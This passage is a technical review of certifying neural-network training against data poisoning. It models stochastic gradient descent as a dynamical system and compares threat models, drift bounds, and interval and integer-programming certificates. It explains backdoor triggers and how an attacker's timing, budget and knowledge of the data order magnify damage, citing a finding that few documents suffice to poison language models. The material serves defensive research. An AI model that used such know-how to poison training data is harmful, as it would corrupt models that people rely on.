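# Bounding the effect of poisoned data on gradient-based training, with training modelled as a stochastic dynamical system

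## Training as a stochastic system with poisoned input

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker alters, adds or relabels some of the training samples, so that the usual training procedure produces a worse model or one with a hidden fault. Because poisoning changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, a few bad samples can affect every later prediction. An attack on a finished model, by contrast, alters a single input and leaves the parameters unchanged.

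Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, sort attacks by goal. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, and a targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, and the model makes errors only when the trigger is present. They cite earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to cause chosen misclassifications. They add that most countermeasures work only against known attack methods, which leaves attackers and defenders in an arms race.

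A mathematical bound would end that race for attackers who can change only a limited amount of the data or training process. For a given training procedure, it would cover every attack within the stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. Researchers call such a result a certificate. A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Many sound methods still fail to certify some true claims because they overestimate what the attacker can achieve.

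One way to derive such bounds uses control theory, the mathematics of steering and stabilising machines. This approach treats training as a system whose parameters change under the influence of the data and chance.

### Gradient descent as a dynamical system

Stochastic gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A loss function L measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one sample, and the gradient ∇L is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. At each step the procedure takes a small selection of training samples, the batch B, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

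θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (α/|B|) · Σ ∇L(θ(t), sample)

The sum runs over the |B| samples in the batch. The learning rate α sets the length of the step.

Nothing from before step t enters the right-hand side except θ(t) itself, and that is what makes training a dynamical system. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, describe it by four objects: the set of possible parameter vectors, the subset in which training may start, the training data (poisoned or not), and the update map f, which gives the next parameters from the current ones and the current batch. Their version leaves no room for chance. Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, add a random term, and the rule becomes

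θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), batch(t), w(t)).

The parameter vector θ(t) is the state of the system, batch(t) is its input, and the random draw w(t) represents the procedure's randomness at step t. The sequence from θ(0) to the final θ(T) is a trajectory, and the reachable set contains every parameter vector that training can reach under some permitted attack. In most control problems the engineer controls the input, but here the attacker controls part of it and the engineer can choose only f.

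*Data-Driven Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Taheri) gives the general definition of a stochastic control system, in which the draws w(0), w(1) and so on are independent and come from the same distribution. Draws in training are not always independent. Programs commonly shuffle the dataset at the start of each pass and then cut it into batches, so a sample used in one batch cannot appear again in that pass, and successive draws depend on each other. Including the shuffled order in the state solves this problem.

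The same trick takes care of momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent in which a step depends on past gradients as well as the present one. Momentum keeps a running average v. With g(t) for the gradient of the current batch and γ for a decay factor below 1, the rule is

v(t+1) = γ v(t) + g(t), θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α v(t+1).

Here the next update depends on v(t) as well as on θ(t) and the batch, so the state is the pair (θ(t), v(t)). Adam's state consists of θ(t), a running average of the gradients, another of their squares, and a step counter used to correct both averages early in training. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, note that their framework can include such optimisers through auxiliary variables of this kind, though these make the problem larger. A model with a million parameters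 has a state of two million numbers under momentum and of three million, plus the counter, under Adam. A poisoned gradient also stays in the running averages after the poisoned sample has left the batch, so two runs can have the same θ at some step and still differ later. Bounding the effect of poisoning from one step to the next therefore requires bounds on the averages as well as on θ.

### What the attacker may change

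A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, how much, and what the attacker knows. Certificates with different threat models are hard to compare even when their numbers are similar, largely because they count poisoned samples differently.

Taheri and colleagues limit the attacker by the poisoned fraction ρ, the share of the training samples that the attacker may change. Sosnin and colleagues, in the mixed-integer paper, instead allow at most n poisoned samples in the whole dataset. The algorithm in their 2024 paper on gradient-based training allows n poisoned samples in every batch, which adds up to 50n over a pass of 50 batches. An attacker with n samples in the dataset can put at most n into any one batch, so a certificate for n per batch also covers n per dataset, but a certificate for n per dataset does not cover n per batch.

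Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that a successful attack takes a nearly constant number of malicious documents, whatever the size of the dataset. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest dataset was about 43 times the smallest, so the fraction that the attacker needed fell by roughly that factor. A certificate for a poisoned fraction of one in a million covers a great many documents in a large enough dataset, whereas a certificate for ten documents covers only ten at any scale.

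The perturbation radius δ is the largest change, in a stated norm, that the attacker may make to one sample. Under the maximum norm, a radius of 0.01 lets the attacker change every pixel of an image by up to 0.01 at once, whereas under the Euclidean norm it limits the combined length of all those changes. Taheri and colleagues apply the radius only to features, the input part of a sample, and leave labels unchanged. The papers by Sosnin's group use separate radii for features and labels. Setting the label radius to zero limits the attacker to clean-label attacks, in which each poisoned sample keeps its original label, and setting the feature radius to zero limits the attacker to label flips.

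These options differ in how much they loosen a certificate. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, Sosnin and colleagues got bounds of about the same width for 5 flipped labels as for 200 samples with altered features, though the width of a bound need not match the strength of real attacks. A flipped label widens the bounds more because it moves across its whole range, whereas a perturbed feature moves by δ. In regression, where the attacker can change numeric labels by small amounts, perturbing features widens the bounds more than perturbing labels by the same radius.

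The most permissive budget sets no radius, so the attacker can insert arbitrary samples or substitute them for existing ones. A single sample with a large enough gradient can then move the parameters any distance in one step, so no finite bound exists unless something limits that step. Sosnin and colleagues limit it by clipping each sample's gradient to a fixed maximum size, which alters the training procedure. In the mixed-integer paper, they instead assume that inserted samples come from a bounded domain, such as the possible range of a physical measurement.

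### Estimating a mean in fifty steps

A small example puts numbers on these differences. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, start from the problem of estimating a mean with the update θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηz(t) plus noise, where z(t) is a data point and η the learning rate. Drop the noise, let θ be a single number, set the learning rate to 0.1 and replace the data point by z̄(t), the average of a batch of 20:

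θ(t+1) = 0.9 θ(t) + 0.1 z̄(t)

This is gradient descent on the loss ½(z − θ)². Training runs for 50 steps, and the attacker may move 5% of each batch, one sample in 20, by at most 10. Repeated substitution gives the final estimate in one line:

θ(50) = 0.9^50 θ(0) + 0.1 · [z̄(49) + 0.9 z̄(48) + … + 0.9^49 z̄(0)]

Two training runs use the same data but start from different parameters. Each update multiplies the difference between them by 0.9, so after 50 steps about 0.5% of the initial difference remains (0.9^50). An update that brings any two parameter vectors closer by a fixed factor is called a contraction.

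Now start both runs at the same point and poison one of them. Moving one sample in 20 by 10 moves the batch average by 0.5 and θ by 0.05, and that push then fades by a factor of 0.9 per step. An attacker who always pushes the same way achieves

0.05 · (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^49) = 0.5 · (1 − 0.9^50) ≈ 0.497.

No permitted attack does better, because every push already has its full size and none cancels another. The figure is therefore the exact worst case, and bounds from general methods can be compared with it. Longer training hardly changes the figure, which tends to 0.5, because contraction shrinks the effect of old poison just as it shrinks the effect of the starting point.

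Suppose next that each step uses one sample instead of 20, and that the attacker controls each sample independently with probability 5%. Bose and colleagues use this model to represent a large population of users who give feedback, a few of them hostile. A poisoned sample now moves θ by 1 instead of 0.05, but only one step in twenty is poisoned on average, so the expected shift is again 0.497. The shift varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, as large as its mean. In about 7.7% of runs the attacker controls no samples and the shift is zero. In 5% the attacker controls the last sample, which alone adds 1. An attacker who controlled all 50 samples would move the estimate by 10 · (1 − 0.9^50), or 9.95, but the probability of that is about 10^−65.

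If an attacker can poison 5% of the whole dataset, or 50 samples out of 1,000, and training passes through the data once, the effect depends on whether the attacker knows the order. One who does can poison the last 50 samples, which fill the final two batches and half of the one before, and move the estimate by 1 + 0.9 + 0.405 = 2.305. One who must choose the same number of samples before a random shuffle moves it by 0.497 on average, with a range from 0.016 to 2.305 depending on the shuffle.

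| Attacker's budget over 50 steps, each change at most 10 | Expected shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| One sample in every batch of 20 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| 50 of 1,000 samples, picked before the shuffle | 0.497 | 2.305 |
| 50 of 1,000 samples, picked with the order known | 2.305 | 2.305 |
| One sample per step, under the attacker's control with probability 5% | 0.497 | 9.95 |

All four rows describe "5% poisoning". The largest shifts differ by a factor of 20.

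### Chance, and what the attacker sees of it

The randomness in training comes from the initial parameters, the order of the samples and any noise added to the updates. The full update rule of Bose and colleagues, for example, adds Gaussian noise as a defence. A certificate can fix the draw from each source, average over the possible draws or allow for the worst one, and it need not treat every source the same way.

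*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the clean and poisoned runs have the same initial parameters and data order, so its certificate covers only one run. The mixed-integer paper makes the same assumption and explains that the guarantee therefore holds for only one random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. This is enough for a developer who kept the seed and wants a guarantee about a model already trained, but retraining with another seed requires a new certificate. Sosnin and colleagues say that their framework can drop these assumptions, but that this takes more computation and loosens the bounds. Taheri and Zamani list ignoring randomness as one of the main weaknesses of earlier methods.

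Averaging gives a guarantee over all the runs the procedure might produce, so some runs can still be bad, whereas a worst-case guarantee must hold for every run. Taheri and colleagues take the worst case over the initial parameters by requiring their conditions to hold for every starting point in the initial set. The worst case over data orders is much harder to compute, because 1,000 samples have 1,000! possible orders.

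In the mean-estimation example, the initial parameters hardly matter. Letting them vary between −1 and 1 adds at most 0.005 on either side, and fixing them removes this effect. The sample order matters more, and the result depends on whether the attacker picks the samples before or after the shuffle. If the attacker sees the order first, the maximum is 2.305 for every order, so the average over orders is also 2.305. The largest average the attacker can achieve by picking samples before the shuffle is 0.497. The average of the maximum is always at least as large as the maximum of the average, and here it is 4.6 times as large. A certificate that claims to hold "on average over the shuffle" needs to specify which of these two quantities it bounds.

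Bose and colleagues make a related distinction between static and dynamic attackers. A static attacker alters the dataset once, before training starts, and is formally a fixed list of samples. A dynamic attacker watches the training trajectory and chooses each poisoned sample in response, so it is formally a rule that maps everything seen so far to the next sample. Dynamic attacks are realistic when a company keeps updating a model on user feedback.

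If the seed is fixed, an attacker who knows everything can compute the whole trajectory in advance and learns nothing by watching it, so Sosnin and colleagues can count adaptive attackers among those their certificates cover. Watching can help when the attacker can't predict the randomness. If the 1,000 samples arrive in an unknown order and the attacker can alter any of them on arrival, the best plan is to wait and spend the whole budget on the last 50. This shifts the estimate by 2.305, which no choice made in advance could guarantee. Under the budget of one sample per batch, watching doesn't help an attacker who wants a higher estimate, because a push has the same effect wherever θ is. It does help an attacker who only wants the estimate to be wrong. Scatter in the clean data moves the estimate to one side of the true mean, and this attacker does best to see which side it is on and push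 it further out.

### Four kinds of statement about the final parameters

The strongest claim is containment, which means that θ(T) lies in a known set S under every permitted attack. In practice S is often a box, with one interval per parameter. Sosnin and colleagues show how such a set bounds the harm from an attack. Let J(θ) be any measure of harm, such as the final model's error on a test set. The worst attack can cause at most the largest value of J on S, so there is no need to search through all the poisoned datasets. The drawback is that S usually contains parameter vectors that no attack can reach, and the largest J may occur at one of those. In the example with one poisoned sample per batch, the tightest S extends 0.497 on either side of the clean result. With one sample per step and S required to cover every random outcome, it extends 9.95 on either side, and almost all of that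 width covers runs that will never happen.

A bound on expected distance deals better with such runs. It has the form E‖θ̃(T) − θ(T)‖ ≤ d, where θ̃ is the poisoned run and θ the clean one, and both runs use the same initial parameters and random draws. For both the batch and the single-sample version of the example, d is 0.497. The bound doesn't determine the distance in any one run, but by Markov's inequality, the probability of a distance of k or more is at most d/k. In the single-sample version, at most a quarter of the runs therefore shift by 2 or more. The variance of the shift is also known for this version, and Cantelli's inequality uses it to lower this limit to about 10%.

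Closeness of two distributions is a claim of another sort, and it comes from the study of privacy. Train many times on dataset A and many times on dataset A′, which differs from it in one sample, and compare how often the final parameters land in a given set. Differential privacy, in the definition that Sosnin and colleagues quote, requires that for every set S

P(θ_A ∈ S) ≤ e^c · P(θ_A′ ∈ S) + τ,

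with c and τ small, and the same with A and A′ exchanged. Distance plays no part in this. If nothing in training is random, each dataset leads to a single parameter vector, and two such vectors a millionth apart fail the condition for any τ below 1, because a small enough set S contains one and misses the other. With a τ of 0.01, on the other hand, one run in a hundred may end anywhere at all. What the condition does control is the frequency of bad outcomes. If clean training goes wrong in 1% of runs, then with c = 0.5 and τ = 0.001 training with one poisoned sample goes wrong in at most 1.75%.

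The remaining kind of claim is a lower bound on the probability that training ends in a safe set, such as all parameter vectors with test accuracy above some threshold. Taheri and Zamani aim for this kind. It is the closest to what a developer wants to know, and each of the other three can lead to it. Containment gives probability 1 if all of S is safe. A bound on expected distance gives a lower bound on the probability, by Markov's inequality, if every parameter vector near the clean result is safe. Closeness of distributions also gives such a bound if clean training reliably ends in the safe set. In the single-sample example, if "safe" means a shift of less than 2, the probability is at least 90%.

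The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee depends on where the randomness comes from. *MIBP-Cert* (2024), a paper on bounding parameters by integer programming, separates deterministic certificates, which come from bounds on the parameters during training, from probabilistic ones, which come from ensembles of models or randomised copies of the data. The defender adds the randomness in these probabilistic methods, whereas in Taheri and Zamani's work it comes from ordinary training. A 95% guarantee there allows up to 5% of training runs to fall outside the safe set.

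## How far a poisoned run drifts from a clean one

The simplest bound on poisoning comes from comparing two training runs with the same seed. One run uses a clean dataset of n samples, and the other uses a copy in which an attacker has replaced r of them. The runs are identical until the first poisoned sample is drawn. After that, clean samples can widen the gap between the runs' parameters, because different parameters give different gradients on the same sample, and each further poisoned sample can widen it directly.

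*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) turned this observation into a bound. Its authors were studying generalisation, the difference between a model's error on its training data and on new data, and wanted to know how much a model depends on any one sample. They therefore compared two datasets that differ in a single sample, but the argument also works for datasets that differ in r samples.

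### The recursion

Let D(t) be the distance between the parameter vectors of the clean and poisoned runs after t steps, and let η be the learning rate. From here on, L is the greatest length any sample's gradient can have. Each step uses one sample.

If that sample is clean, both runs apply the same update map to different parameters. The gap then grows or shrinks by at most some factor q, the expansion factor, so D(t+1) ≤ q·D(t). If the sample is poisoned, each run still moves by at most ηL. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, which adds 2ηL to the gap. A poisoned sample comes up with probability r/n, so the average distance satisfies

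E D(t+1) ≤ q · E D(t) + 2ηL · r/n.

Both runs start at the same point, so D(0) = 0, and repeated substitution gives

E D(T) ≤ 2ηL · (r/n) · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)).

Larger batches don't change this, because a batch of 20 contains on average 20 times as many poisoned samples as a batch of one, each with a twentieth of the weight.

The bound does not depend on the perturbation radius δ, so it is the same for an attacker who can alter each pixel by 0.01 as for one who can substitute any sample whose gradient stays within L. If a change of size δ in a sample changes its gradient by at most Kδ, then ηKδ can replace 2ηL, which tightens the bound when δ is small. With this replacement, the recursion gives exactly 0.497 for the mean-estimation example, where q is 0.9.

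### Three regimes

The expansion factor depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Along a direction with curvature k, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the gap between the two runs by 1 − ηk. Positive curvature shrinks the gap if the learning rate is small enough, and negative curvature widens it. Hardt and colleagues assume that the absolute value of the curvature never exceeds a limit H, a property called smoothness, and distinguish three cases.

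A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some h > 0 everywhere. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights is an example. For learning rates up to 1/H, the factor is q = 1 − ηh and the sum in the bound never exceeds 1/(ηh), so the expected distance stays below 2Lr/(hn) however long training runs. But the gradients of a strongly convex function grow without limit far from its minimum, so no finite L exists. Hardt and colleagues therefore project the parameters back into a bounded region after each step, which never increases the distance between two points.

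If the loss is only convex, the curvature can be zero but not negative, and the factor q is 1 for learning rates up to 2/H. Differences introduced at earlier steps then no longer fade, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps T and equals 2ηLT · r/n.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, whose curvature can be negative. The factor is then q = 1 + ηH, and the bound grows exponentially.

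The table shows the difference for L = 1, H = 1, a poisoned share of 1% and a learning rate of η = 0.01, with h = 0.1 in the strongly convex case. The last row uses only the fact that neither run can move more than ηL per step.

| Loss | Factor q | Bound after 1,000 steps | Bound after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 0.999 | 0.126 | 0.2 |
| Convex | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Non-convex | 1.01 | 419 | 3 × 10^41 |
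| Any, from step lengths alone | – | 20 | 200 |

The non-convex bound of 419 is useless because two runs that each travel at most 10 can't end more than 20 apart. From step 652 onwards, the recursion gives a looser bound than the step lengths alone.

The effect of the poison's timing depends on the regime. In the convex case, the distance is at most 2ηL times the number of poisoned steps, regardless of their order. If training makes whole passes through the data, that number is exactly r per pass, so the bound holds for every run, even against an attacker who knows the order. Poison does the most damage late in training under contraction, as in the mean-estimation example, and early in training under expansion. With q = 1.01, one poisoned sample at the first of 1,000 steps adds 415 to the bound, almost as much as ten poisoned samples placed at random over the whole run add on average. Hardt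 and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in AlexNet, an image classifier whose parameters diverged considerably more when a sample was substituted at the start of each pass than at the end.

### Can a better proof avoid the exponential?

Hardt and colleagues avoid exponential growth by letting the learning rate fall in proportion to 1/t. With a learning rate of 0.1/t and the other constants as before, the recursion gives 0.022 after 1,000 steps and 0.033 after 10,000. But training soon almost stops. The learning rates over the first 1,000 steps add up to 0.75, compared with 10 at the constant rate.

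The proof also relies on a period of training before the altered sample is first used. This works well when one sample in 50,000 is altered, because there is a 98% chance that the first 1,000 steps don't use it. But if 1% of the samples are poisoned, the chance of 1,000 clean steps is about 0.004%, so the approach fails for poisoning on any significant scale.

For a constant learning rate, *Stability of SGD* (2021) gives a lower bound that is also exponential in the number of steps, so any better upper bound needs further assumptions about the loss or the data. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) shows that, even for convex losses, the standard learning rate for a single pass gives a vacuous bound if the loss is not smooth, and that no analysis can do better in high dimension. Many networks use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, so their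 losses are not smooth in the required sense.

### Different starting points and different seeds

The bound does not depend on the initial parameters, because both runs start from the same ones and so their difference starts at zero. It therefore holds for every starting point, and for the average over random starting points. It limits how far apart the two runs end, but does not determine where either one ends.

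If the two runs start a distance d apart, the bound gains a term q^T · d. After 1,000 steps with the factors in the table, 37% of that distance can remain in the strongly convex case and all of it in the convex case. In the non-convex case, it can grow by a factor of about 21,000.

If the two runs take samples in different orders, they use different samples at almost every step. The push of 2ηL can then come at every step instead of one in a hundred. In the convex case, this raises the bound from 0.2 to 20, even if no data is poisoned.

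The bound still guarantees that a clean run and the poisoned run with the same seed are at most 0.2 apart on average over all seeds. The loss on any test sample changes by at most L per unit of distance, so in this example poisoning can raise the average test loss over all seeds by at most 0.2.

### Poisoned data and arbitrary gradients

The recursion uses only the length of a poisoned gradient, so it also covers an attacker who sends made-up gradients directly instead of poisoning the data, as long as none is longer than L. The difference between the two kinds of attack matters once the training procedure tries to filter out bad gradients.

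Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study this drift for training spread over N workers, each with m samples, that send gradients to a central server. Of these workers, b misbehave, where b is less than N/2. Under data poisoning, they corrupt their own data before training starts and then follow the training procedure. Under Byzantine failure, they can send anything at any time and can read every message. The server uses a rule called SMEA, which averages only the group of N − b gradients with the least spread.

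They compare two runs that are both under attack, with datasets that differ in one sample belonging to an honest worker. Their bounds therefore measure how strongly an attacked procedure reacts to a small change in honest data, which determines how well the model generalises, but they do not give the distance between a poisoned run and a clean one.

For convex losses under data poisoning, the loss on any test sample changes by at most

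2ηL²T · [ b/(N−b) + 1/((N−b)m) ],

and Boudou and colleagues construct cases in which the change reaches this order of magnitude. Without misbehaving workers only the second term would remain, and it shrinks as the workers collect more data. The first term does not. With 15 workers, one of them poisoned, and 1,000 samples each, it is 1,000 times as large as the second.

The filter itself causes this. Suppose three workers each send a gradient that is a single number. The first sends 0, the second sends −1, and the third, which holds poisoned data, sends slightly less than 1. The filter averages the closest pair, which is 0 and the third number. If one of the first worker's samples is changed so that its gradient falls slightly below 0, the first and second workers become the closest pair, and training moves in the opposite direction. The same change would barely affect a plain average.

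Byzantine workers can do more damage. Boudou and colleagues prove that when they make up at least a third of the N workers, the term b/(N−b) rises to at least the order of √(b/(N−2b)), where b is the number of misbehaving workers. Ignoring constants, with 15 workers the term rises from 0.5 to 1 when five misbehave, and from 0.9 to 2.6 when seven do.

Two restrictions on poisoned workers explain the gap. Their gradients come from the loss function, so they can't exceed L, and they are similar in two runs with similar parameters. Poisoned workers must also fix their data in advance, whereas Byzantine workers can react. In the construction behind the lower bound, half of the honest workers pull the parameters one way and half the other. The Byzantine workers send values that make the server drop one half, so training drifts steadily to one side. If they see that a single honest sample has changed,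 they switch to values so large that the server discards them, and the drift stops.

In a small simulation of these constructions, with 15 workers and one sample each, the measured generalisation error under poisoning closely matched the theoretical bound. The Byzantine attack produced a larger error than poisoning did for every number of misbehaving workers from one to seven. When fewer than a third of the workers misbehave, no proof yet shows that the two errors differ by more than a constant factor.

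### What real networks do

Hardt and colleagues also measured the drift by training pairs of networks with the same seed on datasets that differed in one sample. They used three image datasets and one text dataset, and recorded the distance between the two networks' parameters every 100 updates. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of updates, even where the theory allows exponential growth.

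In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed the parameters instead of the data. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, altered the copy slightly and trained both to the end with identical randomness. In one version, they altered the copy with one extra gradient step, computed on a random batch and rescaled to a chosen size. A poisoned early batch disturbs training in much the same way.

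They compared the final networks using the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between the two parameter vectors, relative to the losses at its ends. It is unrelated to barrier certificates. A barrier of zero suggests that both networks lie in the same basin of the loss.

The main experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Altering the weights at initialisation by 0.01% of their size was enough to produce a large barrier at the end of training, and so was changing a single weight by less than the hardware's rounding noise. The same alterations had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training, and halfway through training only alterations of about 10% still produced a barrier. A longer warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) and a wider, shallower network both reduced the early sensitivity, but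 even together they did not remove it.

The early phase is thus expansive, meaning that tiny differences become large ones, but the growth does not follow the recursion. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential increase in distance over training, and the final distance barely depended on the size of the alteration. When they fine-tuned a larger network, ResNet-50, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, an early alteration of 0.001% led to a final distance of 39.4, and one of 1% led to 40.4. With a constant expansion factor, the second distance would have been a thousand times the first.

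Distance also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. The two fine-tuned networks that ended about 40 apart had a loss barrier of zero. Larger distances came with higher barriers in ResNet-20 trained from scratch, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height in fine-tuned language models.

A tiny change to a network during training can alter its predictions on individual inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a test in which one random weight is multiplied by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test inputs, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. With shorter training, altering the weight caused far less disagreement than changing the seed. Overall accuracy need not suffer. In the CIFAR-10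 experiments of Kwok and colleagues, all the training set-ups gave average test accuracies between 88% and 90%.

These results limit how useful any bound on distance can be for a deep network trained from scratch. One harmless change to an early batch can lead training to a different solution, so two runs with the same seed often end far apart, and even a perfect bound would then be large. A large distance therefore doesn't show that an attack succeeded. A useful certificate for such a network has to bound accuracy, or the predictions on chosen inputs, more directly.

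### Why the recursion rarely certifies a deep network

To turn the recursion into a certificate, a developer needs values of L and H that hold at every parameter vector either run might reach. Deep networks have no such values in general, because their layers multiply one another. For example, a model with two weights and the loss ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)² has curvature θ₂² in the direction of θ₁, which is 1 when θ₂ is 1 and 100 when θ₂ is 10. Bounding the curvature therefore requires a limit on the weights, which is part of what the bound was supposed to supply. Measuring the curvature along the clean run gives an estimate, but the poisoned run may pass through other regions.

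The bound is very sensitive to errors in these constants because H is in the exponent. Doubling H from 1 to 2 in the example raises the bound after 1,000 steps from 419 to about 4 million. Reducing the poisoned share of the data has much less effect. With H = 1, cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% only delays the bound from reaching 0.2 until step 464, instead of step 241.

Actual training runs are far longer. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 25,000 steps with a learning rate that peaked at 0.1. Even if H were only 1, the expansion factors over such a run would multiply to more than 10^500. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, lowers the factor to 1 + η(H − μ), where μ is the decay rate, but it makes the update a contraction only if μ exceeds H. Kwok and colleagues used a decay rate of 0.0001 for the ResNet-50 they later fine-tuned.

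## Tighter reachable sets by integer programming

Reachability methods don't need the constants that drift bounds require, which deep networks rarely have. After each update, they compute a set that contains every parameter vector the poisoned run could have reached. The fastest set to compute is a box, with one interval per parameter. But boxes grow quickly because interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, treats dependent quantities as independent. Integer programming keeps the dependencies but takes far more computing time.

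### Boxes from training to prediction

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses boxes to certify training and prediction together. The attacker may change every feature of every training sample by up to a radius δ, and then the test input by up to a second radius, but cannot change labels. The poisoned fraction ρ is therefore 100%, but each change is small. In the mean-estimation example, moving all 20 samples of a batch by 0.5 has the same effect as moving one of them by 10.

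The method replaces every number in the training procedure with an interval. Each training feature starts as an interval of half-width δ. Every layer, loss and gradient computation turns its input intervals into intervals that contain all possible results, and the update subtracts an interval of gradients from an interval of parameters. To make a prediction, the method also replaces the test input with an interval and passes it through the network using the final parameter intervals. If the correct class has the highest score for all values in these intervals, no permitted attack could have changed the prediction.

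Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so parameter intervals can never shrink, even where the true update is a contraction. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the standard convergence proof for gradient descent on a convex loss fails for intervals as soon as the box of parameters overlaps the set of possible optima. They concluded that few steps and a small learning rate should help, but in their experiments certified accuracy stayed between 71% and 75% for learning rates from 0.01 to 10. It was highest at a learning rate of 1, probably because faster convergence left fewer steps for errors to accumulate.

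They tested the method on Two-Moons, a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, and on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in the MNIST image dataset. With both radii at 0.001, they certified 75% of test points on Two-Moons when training from scratch. With radii of 0.0001, they certified 60% on the digits, a task where guessing would be right about half the time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level. Starting from a model pretrained on 100 trusted samples raised the certified accuracy.

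Larger radii quickly weaken the guarantee. For two-layer networks on Two-Moons, average certified accuracy fell from 84% at a radius of 0.0001 to 37% at 0.1, and the results varied much more between seeds. The method's advantage is its speed. A hundred passes through Two-Moons took 7.6 seconds, though ordinary training took 0.5 seconds.

### One training step as an integer program

A mixed-integer program maximizes or minimizes a quantity subject to equations and inequalities, where some unknowns must be whole numbers. *MIBP-Cert*, by the same three authors, writes a complete training step in this form. The unknowns are the perturbed data, the current parameters, the value of every neuron, the gradients and the new parameters.

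A layer with weights W and biases b turns its inputs z into u = Wz + b. In a trained network W is known, so this equation is linear. During training, poisoned data may already have changed W, so W and z are both unknown and the equation is bilinear, which makes it much harder to handle.

The ReLU function keeps positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. A binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, expresses this choice through four inequalities:

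z ≥ u, z ≥ 0, z ≤ U·a, z ≤ u − ℓ·(1 − a)

Here u is the input of the ReLU, z is its output, and ℓ and U are any valid lower and upper bounds on u. Setting a to 1 forces z = u, and setting it to 0 forces z = 0. Since a also equals the slope of the ReLU, the gradient equations can reuse it. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·ŷ) for a label y of ±1 and a model output ŷ, has the same shape as the ReLU and needs one more binary variable per sample. The squared loss also fits exactly, because its gradient is linear in the model's output. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, does not fit exactly, so the program replaces it with simpler bounds, which keep the certificate sound but loosen it.

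The last equation is the parameter update. A solver then maximises and minimises each new parameter separately, which takes 2m runs for a model with m parameters. These minima and maxima form a new box, from which the next step starts.

*MIBP-Cert* illustrates the gain with a tiny network. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 2. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), another computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is the second neuron's value minus the first's. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 0 and 4, the second between 0 and 2, and the output between −4 and 2. But the second neuron reaches 2 only when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, and then the first neuron is also 2, so the output is 0. The integer program accounts for this dependence and finds the true range, −4 to 0.

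On Two-Moons with a radius of 0.01, the integer program's exact steps gave a certified accuracy of 81.4%. A method by Sosnin's group that, like FullCert, keeps one interval per parameter reached 69.0% in an equivalent set-up. FullCert reached 71.5%, but that figure comes from the earlier paper, which used more training points and also allowed for a changed test input. At radii of 0.001 and below, all three methods certified between 82% and 84%, with the integer program slightly behind the other two. Its advantage over FullCert was clearer on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, where it certified 51% of test cases at a radius of 0.01, compared with FullCert's 38%.

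Computing time rises steeply with model size. One pass through Two-Moons took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152 parameters. A larger radius also makes the search harder because more neurons can switch on or off. With batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps at a radius of 0.01 and 174,552 at a radius of 0.1.

Integer programs can also describe changes to the data that a radius cannot describe. The same mathematics applies when data are unreliable but nobody has attacked them. *MIBP-Cert* gives an example using a health survey of 714 adults over 50 and a model that predicts how often they visit a doctor. If every missing answer could have been any valid answer, 95.8% of the model's predictions for test respondents would still be certain. If respondents may have rated their mental health one grade too high, the figure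 is 91.5%.

### Restoring the contraction

The update in the mean-estimation example, written as gradient descent, is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − 0.1·(θ(t) − z̄(t)). Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of θ(t) as different unknowns, so it multiplies the interval's width by 1.1 instead of 0.9 at each step. With one poisoned sample per batch, the bound after 50 steps is 58.2, although the true worst case is 0.497.

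A program for a single step is enough to fix this, because it uses the same variable for both occurrences of θ(t). The largest possible θ(t+1) is then 0.9 times the largest θ(t) plus the effect of the data. Repeating the calculation 50 times gives exactly 0.497.

One step at a time is no longer enough when a model has several parameters. Suppose the model estimates the mean as a sum of two parameters, θ₁ + θ₂, and training uses a learning rate of 0.05. Each parameter then follows

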